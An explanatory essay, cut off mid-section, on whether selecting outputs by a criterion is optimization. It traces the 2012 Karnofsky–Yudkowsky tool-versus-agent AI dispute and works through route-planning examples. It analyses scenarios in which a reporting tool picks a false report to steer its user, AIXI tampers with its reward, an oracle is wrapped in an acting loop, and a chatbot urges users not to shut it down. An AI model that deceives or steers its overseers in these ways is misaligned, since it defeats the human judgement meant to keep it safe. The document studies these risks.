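# Whether ranking and selecting outputs by a criterion already amounts to optimization

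## What ranking, selecting and optimizing mean

Many computer programs compare possible answers and return the one that scores best. Route planners do this with roads, chess engines with moves and search engines with documents. In 2012 a dispute arose over whether such a program already optimizes, and whether it could do the harm that people fear from autonomous AI. That May, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected a safer design, an AI that would work like Google Maps, scoring the options and showing a person the best one without acting on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that such a system would need much the same internal machinery as one that acts, and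 that the process of choosing could itself be dangerous.

### List, score, return

All these programs share three steps. They list the possible outputs, score each one, and return the one with the highest score. The *option set* is everything the program could choose from. The *criterion* is the rule or function that produces the scores. If A is the option set and s the criterion, the program returns the member a of A for which s(a) is largest, an operation mathematicians call argmax.

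Suppose A holds eight flights from Oslo to Lisbon and s ranks them by fare, cheapest first. The program compares the eight fares and returns the flight at 92 euros. It cannot return a flight that isn't in A, and the eleven-hour wait in Frankfurt doesn't affect the result because s depends only on the fare. If s ranked the same flights by total travel time, the program would return a different one.

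Karnofsky's tool and the agent he contrasted it with share this program. They differ only in what they do with the result, which the tool reports to a person and the agent carries out. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread on the proposal, one commenter reduced the tool to its simplest case: a function that takes a list of values, returns the number of the best option and leaves the user to act on it.

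### Optimization as hitting a small target

Four years before the dispute, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had proposed to measure optimization by the smallness of the target that a process hits. The measure needs an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and some way to count them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that came about, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. With N options, of which k score at least as well as the chosen one (k includes the chosen one itself), this comes to

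bits = log₂(N / k).

Choosing the best of 8 flights is a choice of 3 bits, and choosing the best of 1,024 is a choice of 10 bits. Each further bit halves the share of options that are at least as good as the one chosen. If four of the eight flights tie for the lowest fare, the same program makes a choice of only 1 bit. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million solution, so making the list of 1,024 about a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits.

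Yudkowsky was measuring outcomes in the world, and a list of flights is only an output. But he allowed a similar calculation for plans, based on how improbably good a plan is among all possible plans. That version fits a program that returns an answer and stops. Bits of selection in this sense measure how narrow the choice was, not what happened after somebody read the answer.

On this account the flight program optimizes, and the only question left is how much. A random draw from the list of eight hits the 3-bit target one time in eight, but the odds of hitting a 10-bit target in a list of 1,024 are one in 1,024. This is why Yudkowsky treated a highly optimized result as strong evidence that some optimizing process produced it. He added that describing something as optimization must predict better than a plain mechanical description does, which it doesn't for a coin that always lands heads.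 The flight program meets this condition once the list is long. Few people could trace its thousand comparisons in advance, but anyone who knows the criterion can predict that it will return a cheap flight.

A score in bits depends on the baseline. Adding 1,016 very expensive flights to the original eight raises the program's score to 10 bits, even though it returns the same ticket. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a related doubt about what "a million random tries" means, and a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay complained that the figure ignores the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit by assuming a default distribution, which represents what one would expect to happen if nobody acted. These complaints are reasons not to compare a flight search with a chess game in bits, but they matter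 much less when comparing two programs that use the same criterion on the same option set.

### Optimization as a search inside the system

Yudkowsky's number depends only on the result and its alternatives. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted a definition based on how the result is produced. They worried that training might produce a neural network that runs its own search, using a criterion no programmer specified, so they had to distinguish a network that searches from one that merely performs well. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

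Planning algorithms are optimizers, and so are the learning algorithms that adjust a network's weights. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but most of them do not optimize anything themselves.

The flight program fits the definition almost word for word, since its set of options is the search space and its criterion is the objective. It counts as an optimizer whether it compares two flights or a thousand.

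Where the comparing happens does make a difference. Suppose an engineer runs the program overnight for every pair of cities and stores the winning flights in a table. The table then gives the same answers as the program, and measured in bits, those answers are just as narrow. Under the 2019 definition the program is an optimizer and the table is not, because the search finished before the table went into use. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Evan Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and contrasted it with others, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which we ascribe beliefs and aims to a system wherever doing so predicts its behaviour.

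### Selection and control

Abram Demski responded in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimizer" for two rather different things, and that Hubinger and colleagues had defined only one of them.

Selection is optimization that can score many options before it outputs one. Demski's standard case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that scores a candidate solution, then repeatedly alters and rescores it, accepting some changes for the worse early on so that it does not get stuck in a local optimum. Bad candidates only waste computing time, because only the final output counts and a candidate's quality does not depend on which ones came before it.

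Control is optimization that steers a single course of events as it unfolds. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its flight using readings from its sensors. It flies only one path, so it cannot try a thousand and keep the best, and a wrong turn early on limits what later turns can achieve. This makes its optimization harder to measure in bits. Few of the paths the missile might have flown would hit the target, but somebody has to decide which unflown paths to count. With selection, the alternatives are already listed, so comparing the output with a random pick is straightforward.

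A controller can work without searching. A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever its sensor reads too high or too low, and a plant, which Demski likens to a very complex thermostat, achieves complicated goals without any visible representation of them. The 2019 definition excludes such controllers, as well as the bottle cap. Demski found the definition reasonable for some purposes but too narrow for others, since a powerful controller might do serious damage without planning it.

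The flight program is nearly pure selection. Demski points out that when scoring takes little enough computation, a program can check every option and output the highest-scoring one directly. The flight program is also close to the weakest form of selection, a filter that accepts and rejects in a single pass. Natural selection does much more because it repeats the pass, each time on the offspring of the survivors.

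The two kinds are often nested. A chess program, for instance, controls the course of a game by running a selection process at every move. Demski stresses that such a search can do only as well as the model that supplies its scores, while the success of the choice depends on its real consequences.

The line between selection and control is also blurry. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The machines stay the same, as options do in selection, but every pull costs real money, so Demski classes the problem as control. By the end of the essay, Demski suspects that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. The vocabulary also varies. In a later essay, *Optimisation*, "selective" describes behaviour shaped by evolution or training, and a program that searches ahead in Connect Four is the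 opposite, "predictive". In Demski's terms, that search is clearly selection.

### Optimization as a tendency to recover

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. Flint treats a program and its surroundings as a single system. Unlike Yudkowsky, who looks at how improbable the final state is, Flint looks at how well the system recovers from disturbances.

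Flint's main computing example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly shifts x a little in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². From a guess of 1, with a step size of 0.001, the slope is −4 and the next guess is 1.004; after many steps the program settles at 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.7 while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer, whereas most software can't recover from that kind of interference. A start at −1 leads to the negative root, so only some starting numbers lead to the positive one, although Flint treats any starting number as safe.

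The flight program also fails Flint's test, although it counts as an optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues and performs 10 bits of selection by Yudkowsky's measure. The program goes through 1,024 flights, keeping the cheapest so far in one memory cell. If someone overwrites that cell halfway through with an invented flight at 1 euro, no remaining fare beats it, and the program returns a flight that does not exist. A version that cleared the cell and reread the whole list every minute would pass the test, though it picks by the same criterion from the same options.

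Flint's verdict can change again when the system includes the user. Suppose a traveller who has to be in Lisbon by Friday runs the program, books a ticket, and runs it again if the airline cancels. Traveller and program together recover from many disturbances and still reach Lisbon, so Flint would call the whole an optimizing system. He would not expect an answer to the question of which part does the optimizing. He gives the example of a person trying to earn money, who could not continue without a liver, though it makes no sense to call the liver the optimizer.

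Flint's account has its own problems. It requires a process that unfolds in time, so it does not easily fit a program that solves for the best value in one algebraic step. It is also very broad. According to a review published beneath the essay, if this kind of optimization were what distinguished AI risk, pandemics and runaway global warming would belong to the same class, although these dangers are very different and call for different remedies.

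### Whether selecting is optimizing, and whether it is dangerous

A system can optimize without being dangerous. In *an oversight in risks from learned optimization*, a critic of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues points out that people use optimization algorithms safely all the time. For example, simulated annealing helps predict protein structures. Training a very small neural network is also optimization by any definition, but it poses no danger because none of the networks that training could find is capable of harm. On this view, danger depends on what is in the search space and how the system evaluates it. The critic accuses Hubinger and colleagues of blurring this, which is only partly fair. They single out as their main concern optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world", and they concede that nobody knows whether search is necessary or sufficient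 for a system to pursue a coherent and unsafe objective.

*Agent-like risk* is the harm that people fear from agents, in which a system's outputs push people or events towards its criterion in ways nobody chose, for example by deceiving users or gathering resources. Karnofsky had this in mind when he wrote that Google Maps has no reason to "trick" him. The long wait in Frankfurt is only a poor answer. But the same program can produce agent-like risk when it chooses among different options. Suppose the options are 1,024 messages that a booking site could display, and the criterion is the predicted chance that a visitor buys. The winner may well be a false warning that only one seat remains. If a manager had ordered the warning, that would be ordinary dishonesty. Here nobody ordered it, and the customer is still misled by the output of a program that lists, scores and returns options.

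How hard a program selects also matters because of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure when it is used for hard selection. *New paper* (2018), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), states more generally that any statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

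The mildest, which he calls regressional, is that the option with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. Suppose that each option's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of an option's quality is then half its score. The top score among 8 options averages about 2.0, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.0. Among 1,024 options, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. Selecting from more options still gives a better winner on average, but its score overstates its quality by about 2.3 instead of 1.0.

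In the extremal case, selecting harder can make the result worse. The lowest of eight fares is probably a bargain, but the lowest of a thousand may be a typing error or a fraud. In the causal case, the selector's own action creates the problem, as when a program recommends airports with short queues and sends so many people there that the queues grow. The adversarial case requires a second party, such as an airline that learns the program ranks by fare, cuts its fare and adds the difference to its baggage fee.

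Goodhart's law and agent-like risk overlap, but they are not the same. The airline's trick leaves the traveller with a bad ticket, but all the program has done is rank badly. The false seat warning is also a Goodhart failure, because predicted sales are a fair guide to customer satisfaction only while the messages on the list are honest. In that case, though, the output also misleads the person who was supposed to judge it.

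## The 2012 proposal for a tool-mode AI and the reply

Karnofsky worked out his proposal a year before he published it. In May and June 2011 he presented it to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and had become a major donor to the Singularity Institute. They spoke once by phone and then emailed for six weeks. They released the transcript and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), which contain early versions of most of the public arguments of 2012.

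### The emails of 2011

By phone, Karnofsky suggested that anyone who could build a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could also make it report the results and do nothing else. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself also has to be safe. In his extreme case, a powerful system converts the whole planet into computing machinery to produce or check an answer. Karnofsky replied by email that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight without rewriting their own code, by running procedures people already understood faster and more reliably. If people came to understand prediction equally well, he argued, they could program computers to do it in the same way.

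Tallinn hadn't considered this scenario. A day later he wrote back with three possible cases for an *oracle*, the usual name for an AI that only answers questions. If the oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code would do, it is not much more powerful than its makers. If it can predict them and makes the changes, the result is runaway self-improvement. If it can predict them but for some reason leaves its code alone, the situation is unstable, because anyone could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. For example, the program could repeatedly ask the oracle which data packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

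Such a master program needs only a few lines of code. It queries the oracle for the best next action, carries it out and repeats, leaving the oracle unchanged. In Demski's terms, the oracle does the selection and the loop adds control. All the difficult engineering is in the oracle.

Karnofsky thought few people would want to do this. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless somebody connects it to the car, which is neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. When Tallinn asked him whether the extension was trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that can only send packets may achieve less than a well-funded human. They disagreed more about motive. Karnofsky argued that a greedy owner would use the system to design weapons and take control of the world, and would be very unwilling to let it act for itself. This argument covers only owners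 who fear losing control. An owner might also connect the master program because approving every step is tedious.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

On 17 May Tallinn questioned whether anyone could build a powerful AI that maximizes nothing. He wrote that an oracle may have the implicit goal of maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI contains subroutines with an explicit instruction to maximize something. Karnofsky replied that he had often heard this argument but that it had never made sense to him, except for programs that rewrite themselves or collect their own data. He wrote out a program to show what he meant.

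Suppose the owner of a bakery uses it to decide how many loaves to bake tomorrow.

The first line turns the owner's request into a utility function, which takes an outcome and returns a number, here the profit in euros. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person does.

The second line starts a loop over a fixed list of possible actions. The bakery's list might hold 64 quantities, from 5 loaves to 320 in steps of 5.

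Inside the loop, the code calls `prediction_function`, which takes one action and a fixed body of data and returns the predicted outcome. From three years of sales records, it might predict that if the owner bakes 140 loaves, customers will buy 133 and 7 will go stale.

The next line applies the utility function to that outcome. If a loaf costs 1 euro to make and sells for 3, the score for 140 loaves is 259 euros.

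The last line of the loop compares this score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it and its action. If the two are equal, the program keeps the earlier action.

When the loop ends, the program calls `report` on the winning action. Karnofsky imagined a display like a route map that would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and assumptions.

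With A for the list of actions, D for the data, f for the prediction function and U for the utility function, the program reports

a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), taken over all a in A.

This is the list-score-return program again, with s(a) = U(f(a, D)) as its criterion. If one quantity scores higher than the other 63, choosing it provides 6 bits of selection. The pseudocode also shows that the tool has a utility function, although Karnofsky wrote a year later that a tool has no "driving utility function of any kind". The program builds a new U for each question and applies it only to predicted outcomes of the listed actions, so the two statements are compatible if Karnofsky meant that such a function does not drive the tool.

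Karnofsky said that only `prediction_function` needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn named `prediction_function`. He explained in June that the two of them had defined the system as better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, which made the function "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky considered the function a straightforward calculation. He wrote that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that computers already apply complex formulas to complex data without interfering in the world.

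Karnofsky described what the function returns, whereas Tallinn asked what a machine would have to do to return it. For the bakery, a statistical fit to past sales is enough. To work out how to cure a particular cancer, the function might have to design experiments, write new software or model how doctors will respond, and Karnofsky's code doesn't specify how it would do any of this.

Near the end, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a chain of conditions. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with at least human-level ability across the board, would have to be a tool. It would have to have no side effects, such as seizing extra resources or giving manipulative answers, and nobody could use it to build an AGI that was not a tool. Tallinn put the probability of the whole chain below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after weighing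 other evidence. Karnofsky accepted the summary as roughly fair but objected that one can rephrase any prediction as a long chain. He thought the scenario in which the institute's work turned out to be useful was the one that required many questionable things to be true.

### Report the action or execute it

In the May 2012 post, Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that also score well, whereas the agent executes the action. He argued that programmers can always write this second step as a display, since they can separate the two steps in practically all modern software. *Tools versus agents*, a response to the post, gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human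 suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, while a tool shows it to a person, who can refuse.

Karnofsky added that neither of the tool's steps, nor the two together, amounts to "an instruction to maximize a parameter". He called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. The first claim initially looks false, because step 1 consists of finding a maximum.

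Whether Karnofsky's claim is false depends on what P refers to. If P is the profit the bakery program predicts for each quantity of bread, the claim is false, because step 1 instructs the program to find the largest prediction. That makes the program an optimizer by the 2019 definition of Hubinger and colleagues, whether it prints the result or starts the mixers. If P is the money in the till, the claim is true, because the program contains no instruction to raise it. Running the program all night would not change the amount in the till if the owner threw the printouts away.

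The agent's two steps, calculating an action and executing it, don't mention raising P in the world either. Only their combination raises P. The agent uses P to select what happens, whereas the tool uses P to select the action that its report describes, and a fixed procedure determines how the report reads. Karnofsky expected no trickery from a tool because no part of it compares two versions of a report and keeps the one that leads to more profit.

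His claim therefore holds only while the reporting step stays fixed. Suppose the programmer lets step 2 choose among eight versions of the report, picking the one with the highest predicted profit after the owner reads it. The records show that the owner always bakes a tenth fewer loaves than the program recommends. If the report says 140, the most profitable number, the owner bakes 126, but if it says 155, the owner bakes about 140. The program therefore chooses the false report. It still only displays a report and executes nothing, but it misinforms the person whose judgement was supposed to keep it safe.

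Karnofsky acknowledged that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He also answered some objections to the first step. One was that a program might do something dangerous to gather data. He replied that a tool takes its data set D as given. If more data would help, it can print a proposal to collect some, and people can gradually stop reviewing the kinds of proposals that have proved safe. Another objection concerned self-improvement. He replied that one could run such a process for a set number of rounds and end up with a new tool.

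### The claim of 2008 that answering needs goals

Karnofsky complained that the institute had published almost nothing on tools. The closest thing he had found was Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), and he quoted its central passage. In it, Yudkowsky imagines someone asking why an AI couldn't just answer questions without having any goals. He replies that the AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, distil its sensor data and pick an answer from all possible responses. Each of these tasks means hitting a small target, and Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target a process hits.

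People overlook the optimization behind an answer, Yudkowsky argued, because answering a question rarely feels like pursuing a goal. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything, yet the answer depended on a brain that evolution had optimized, a watch that somebody had designed, and an implicit wish to answer. Yudkowsky did not mind if readers quibbled about the word "goal", as long as they accepted that the optimization had to be present and very strong. Strong optimization has side effects. Natural selection optimized humans only for replication, but it produced creatures who have their own psychological drives and have altered much of the Earth's land.

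Karnofsky found the passage vague. He wrote that it did not address his comparison to existing software, which he said casts doubt on the idea that powerful optimization processes cannot run in tool mode.

Yudkowsky was right that picking a good answer is itself optimization. But he also wrote that a goal of answering questions must lead to further goals, such as acquiring information and improving the AI's own code. That does not follow from the picking alone, because Google Maps chooses among a very large number of routes without developing either goal. Those goals are much more plausible for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, one that reaches superhuman ability by improving itself.

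### The reply of 2012

A few weeks after Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky published *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He defended the institute's priorities, but mostly asked how the parts of the program described in the 2011 emails were supposed to work. He counted four "magical" components, meaning ones that nobody had yet explained how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world well enough to predict the consequences of actions, a planner that finds a good action without trying them all, and a function that explains the result to the user.

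Karnofsky had written the planner as a loop over every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that real route planners don't work like that, and that fast methods such as weighted A* guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. On harder problems, the gap between the answer found and the best one grows. The answer then depends partly on the criterion and partly on which answers the search finds easily, so knowing the criterion is no longer enough to predict what the program will return.

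Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where scoring a solution is as easy as counting its moves. A cube allows 18 moves at each turn, so there are 18²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 400 million years to try them all. According to him, it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a computer algorithm that solves any position in at most 20.

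He also used the cube against Karnofsky's idea that engineers could copy the brain's own method of prediction and run it on better hardware. People found 20-move solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle, inventing a different method and writing a program that used it, rather than by relying on the brain's own planning. So a planner would have to do original research in computer science and write its own code to improve on humanity's best solutions.

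This argument applies to the system in the emails, which Karnofsky expected to invent superweapons and cure every disease, but not to Google Maps or to a cube solver that runs a method its programmers supplied. It also weakens his description of `prediction_function` as a straightforward calculation, because a function that writes and runs new programs is much harder to inspect than a formula. It does not show that such a function would do anything outside the computer.

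Explanation, the last component, led Yudkowsky to his main warning. Some answers have reasons that no person can follow, as when Deep Blue recommends a pawn move after evaluating billions of positions. Similarly, the planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no one could verify by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make and test the protein, but testing only helps with plans that are safe to test. Yudkowsky expected that after users had to take a dozen answers on faith, they would ask for plans that people can understand, and the programmers would add that requirement to the criterion.

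The program would then need a model of the user's mind. Yudkowsky writes more formally that it would model both the user and the universe, predict how well the user's beliefs will match the facts, and select an explanation on that basis. This is a second search, over possible things to tell a person.

To show what might go wrong, Yudkowsky simplified an example by Viliam Bur, a commenter on Karnofsky's post. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will commit suicide after reading this. The prediction comes true, the disease is gone, and the treatment cost nothing, so the answer is perfect by the criteria of accuracy and cost.

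Changing the criterion creates a different problem. If the program scores explanations only by how good the outcome is, it may select a falsehood that leads the user to do something useful, as the bakery program did with its 155 loaves. If it scores them by the user's happiness, it will favour explanations that persuade people to take drugs. Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and that people judge it by how harmless it sounds, though he did not say that any one of these failures was certain.

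Bur's case does not follow from Karnofsky's pseudocode as written, because that program scores actions, not reports. Whether it can still arise depends on what the prediction function predicts, a question that a commenter raised in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The function might estimate what happens if people carry out action a, or what happens if the program outputs a. Only the second reading takes the patient's despair into account, and under it a self-fulfilling diagnosis can score highest. The pseudocode does not specify which is meant. If engineers trained the predictor on records of what happened after its earlier reports, they could end up with the second reading without having chosen it.

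Yudkowsky also denied that tools are the natural form of software. A computer does not ask permission before it reallocates memory, and a car applies stability control without suggesting it first. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. He wrote that people notice the programs that talk to them and forget the rest, where human advice isn't worth the effort of getting it. Tallinn had argued that a program that reports could easily be turned into one that acts, and Yudkowsky now gave an ordinary reason to do it.

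### The comments on AIXI

In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise by applying his idea to AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. AIXI considers all programs that could be generating its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. According to Yudkowsky, talking to the institute's staff had led Hutter to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

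Karnofsky proposed that if anyone ever found an efficient approximation of AIXI, they should use it without letting it act. The program would compute the best policy from Hutter's equation. Fixed algorithms would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, so that no utility function influenced the printing or the answers. People would examine the policy and adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, then carry it out by other means. They would repeat this many times and automate more only once they trusted the results. Karnofsky claimed that this would be better than developing a theory of safe goals in advance, because it allowed people to learn from experiments.

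Yudkowsky raised two difficulties, the first of which concerns the criterion. AIXI's equation defines reward over the agent's own inputs, so one can ask it to optimize any aspect of its sensor data but no quality of the outside world. The programs inside it may represent the universe as atoms, quantum fields or something stranger, and the designers cannot tell which part of a representation stands for the thing they care about. The bakery could ask for a high number on the till's display, but the best policy might then be to tamper with the display.

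The second difficulty is printing the policy in a form a person can understand. An AIXI policy is a string of raw output signals, and translating it requires some account of what people understand and care about. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A useful answer to "What will be the effect?" has to mention the music. A program that doesn't account for the music's value may leave it out, and a program that lists every consequence will never finish.

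The second objection does more damage to Karnofsky's procedure. Inspection is meant to let people spot problems, such as a plan to tamper with the display, and adjust the program, but they cannot do this unless they can read the policy.

Karnofsky admitted that these problems sounded very hard when stated abstractly, but he thought ordinary software had repeatedly overcome them. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and a dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him. It still makes good predictions about real roads, and its map lets him see what it is proposing and why. Developers achieve this by building software, examining it through an interface and improving it step by step. They don't prove their algorithms are safe before running them, and Karnofsky saw no reason why AGI development should be different.

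Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with Google Maps, which is far simpler than a brain. He had seen too many arguments in which each person picks a favourite group of similar cases and insists that the future must resemble it, a habit he called "reference class tennis". He considered the winning entry in the Netflix Prize a better guide. The contest was to predict which films people would like, and the winner blended 107 algorithms. He thought it would be hard to find out why it recommended anything. Yudkowsky planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total trouble and possibly where his plans would fail.

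Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix team did have good interfaces for understanding its system, and he asked for real cases where building a system and inspecting it had failed. One commenter named cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software, whose developers try to prove correctness first. Another pointed out that cryptographic proofs also fail. For example, a proof may treat a computation as abstract, while an attacker recovers the secret key by measuring how long a real processor takes.

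Testing step by step works when the tester can recognize a bad answer and survive it. A baker who follows a recommendation and has to throw away half the bread knows by evening that something went wrong, whereas Bur's patient learns nothing. The problem is harder to notice for the baker who reads "155", because profits are good and there is no reason to look for a fault. An interface would reveal the trick only if it showed how the program had chosen the wording, and Karnofsky's procedure avoids the trick only by not optimizing the wording at all.

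### What Karnofsky had changed his mind about by 2016

Four years later Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization that grew out of GiveWell, and had come to see the risks of advanced AI as an outstanding cause for philanthropy. He explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

In 2012 Karnofsky had taken the lack of support from computer scientists as a sign that they knew of some strong argument against the institute, and his best guess was that it concerned tools and agents. He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on machine learning. Many of their colleagues had no specific reasons to dismiss the subject, but had little interest in it or feared appearing unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made much the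 same case as the institute and was received far better than Karnofsky expected. He found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no machine-learning researcher use anything like his distinction. That made him think it less likely that the distinction mattered at all.

The experts' failure to mention the distinction is weak evidence against it. Karnofsky also concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and if nobody was an expert, we can infer little about whether an argument is sound from the supposed experts' silence.

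His technical reasons carry more weight. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, and Karnofsky thought this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning and reinforcement learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results. In 2012 he had acknowledged both possibilities but thought them unlikely. The loss of transparency affects his proposal most, since a person who approves plans but cannot examine the reasons for them is a much weaker safeguard.

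He wrote that he still saw some potential in tools, but that he now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. He did not say that a tool would be no safer than an agent if someone could build one.

### Who predicted better

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) put this question to readers of LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued. It also included Gwern Branwen's later prediction that agents would outcompete tools, for comparison. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing chatbots so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could.

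Another discussion bears on the first of Yudkowsky's four components, understanding what a user wants. Researchers at MIRI had used the story of an enchanted broom that is ordered to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because flooding raises the probability that the cauldron is full. A commenter observed that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with a good deal of common sense, and argued that if it were so difficult to convey an ordinary goal to a general system, GPT-4 should already have been failing in obvious ways by taking instructions too literally. The commenter still thought that deception and the pursuit of power were valid concerns. Understanding a request is only part of what Yudkowsky asked for, since a system can understand what people want and still select its answers by some other criterion.

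*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* drew less agreement on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since single systems had become far more general than the tool camp expected but were also, to the reader's surprise, extremely non-agentic. Another objected that models which imitate people pick up some of their agency, and mentioned that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to shut it down. A third thought the distinction confused, arguing that the danger lies in answers good enough to steer the future towards a narrow target, and that it hardly matters whether the system producing them can also act. This reader added that when the laboratory hadn't given the models the means to act, people on the internet had quickly written programs that did. Tallinn had described such a master program twelve years earlier.

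One reader said they would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without people, and could not learn as they went, unless a coordinated slowdown was the cause. By December 2026, with more than a year left, language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. They are no longer autocomplete, even if their ability to learn on the job is open to dispute.

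Karnofsky was right about what people would build for a few years, and Tallinn and Gwern have been right since. The first widely used general systems answered questions and left the acting to their users. But they lacked the separate, readable step of listing and scoring actions that he had expected, and developers soon put them inside loops that act. His other claim, that a system is safer while it only reports, doesn't depend on what people built, because they may well prefer the more dangerous of two designs.

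## Route planners

Karnofsky modelled his tool on Google Maps, so how a route planner works is a good test of what he wrote about tools. A planner stores the road network as a *graph*, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. Each link has a weight, such as the minutes it takes to drive, and the program returns the route whose links have the lowest total weight. The difficulty is finding that route without adding up every possible one.

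### Dijkstra's algorithm on five towns

Suppose a driver wants to go from town A to town E. The map has three other towns, B, C and D, and six two-way roads:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A–B | 4 |
| A–C | 6 |
| B–D | 9 |
| B–E | 10 |
| C–D | 5 |
| D–E | 7 |

Only four routes from A to E avoid visiting a town twice. A–B–E takes 14 minutes, A–C–D–E takes 18, A–B–D–E takes 20 and A–C–D–B–E takes 30. A program could easily list all four. But a grid of streets ten blocks by ten has 184,756 routes between opposite corners, even counting only those that never head backwards.

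The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a way round this in 1959. His algorithm records the shortest time found so far to each town. It repeatedly picks the unfinished town with the shortest time, marks it as finished, and checks whether the roads out of it give a quicker way to its neighbours.

| Town finished | Minutes from A | Shortest times so far to unfinished towns |
|---|---|---|
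| A | 0 | B 4, C 6 |
| B | 4 | C 6, D 13, E 14 |
| C | 6 | D 11, E 14 |
| D | 11 | E 14 |
| E | 14 | none left |

When the program finishes C, it finds an 11-minute route to D and drops the 13-minute one through B. The route to E through D takes 18 minutes, so the program keeps the 14-minute one. It then recovers the route by working backwards from E to B to A.

Once the algorithm finishes a town, the time to that town is final, because any other route there would have to pass through an unfinished town that takes at least as long to reach, and no road takes less than zero minutes. The algorithm therefore finds the best route while handling each town once. On the ten-by-ten grid, it handles at most 121 junctions. If only one of the 184,756 routes is the fastest, picking it is a choice of about 17.5 bits.

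### A* and weighted A*

Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out in all directions. In the example, it finished D, which is not on the best route. The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") reduces this wasted work by adding an estimate of the time still to go.

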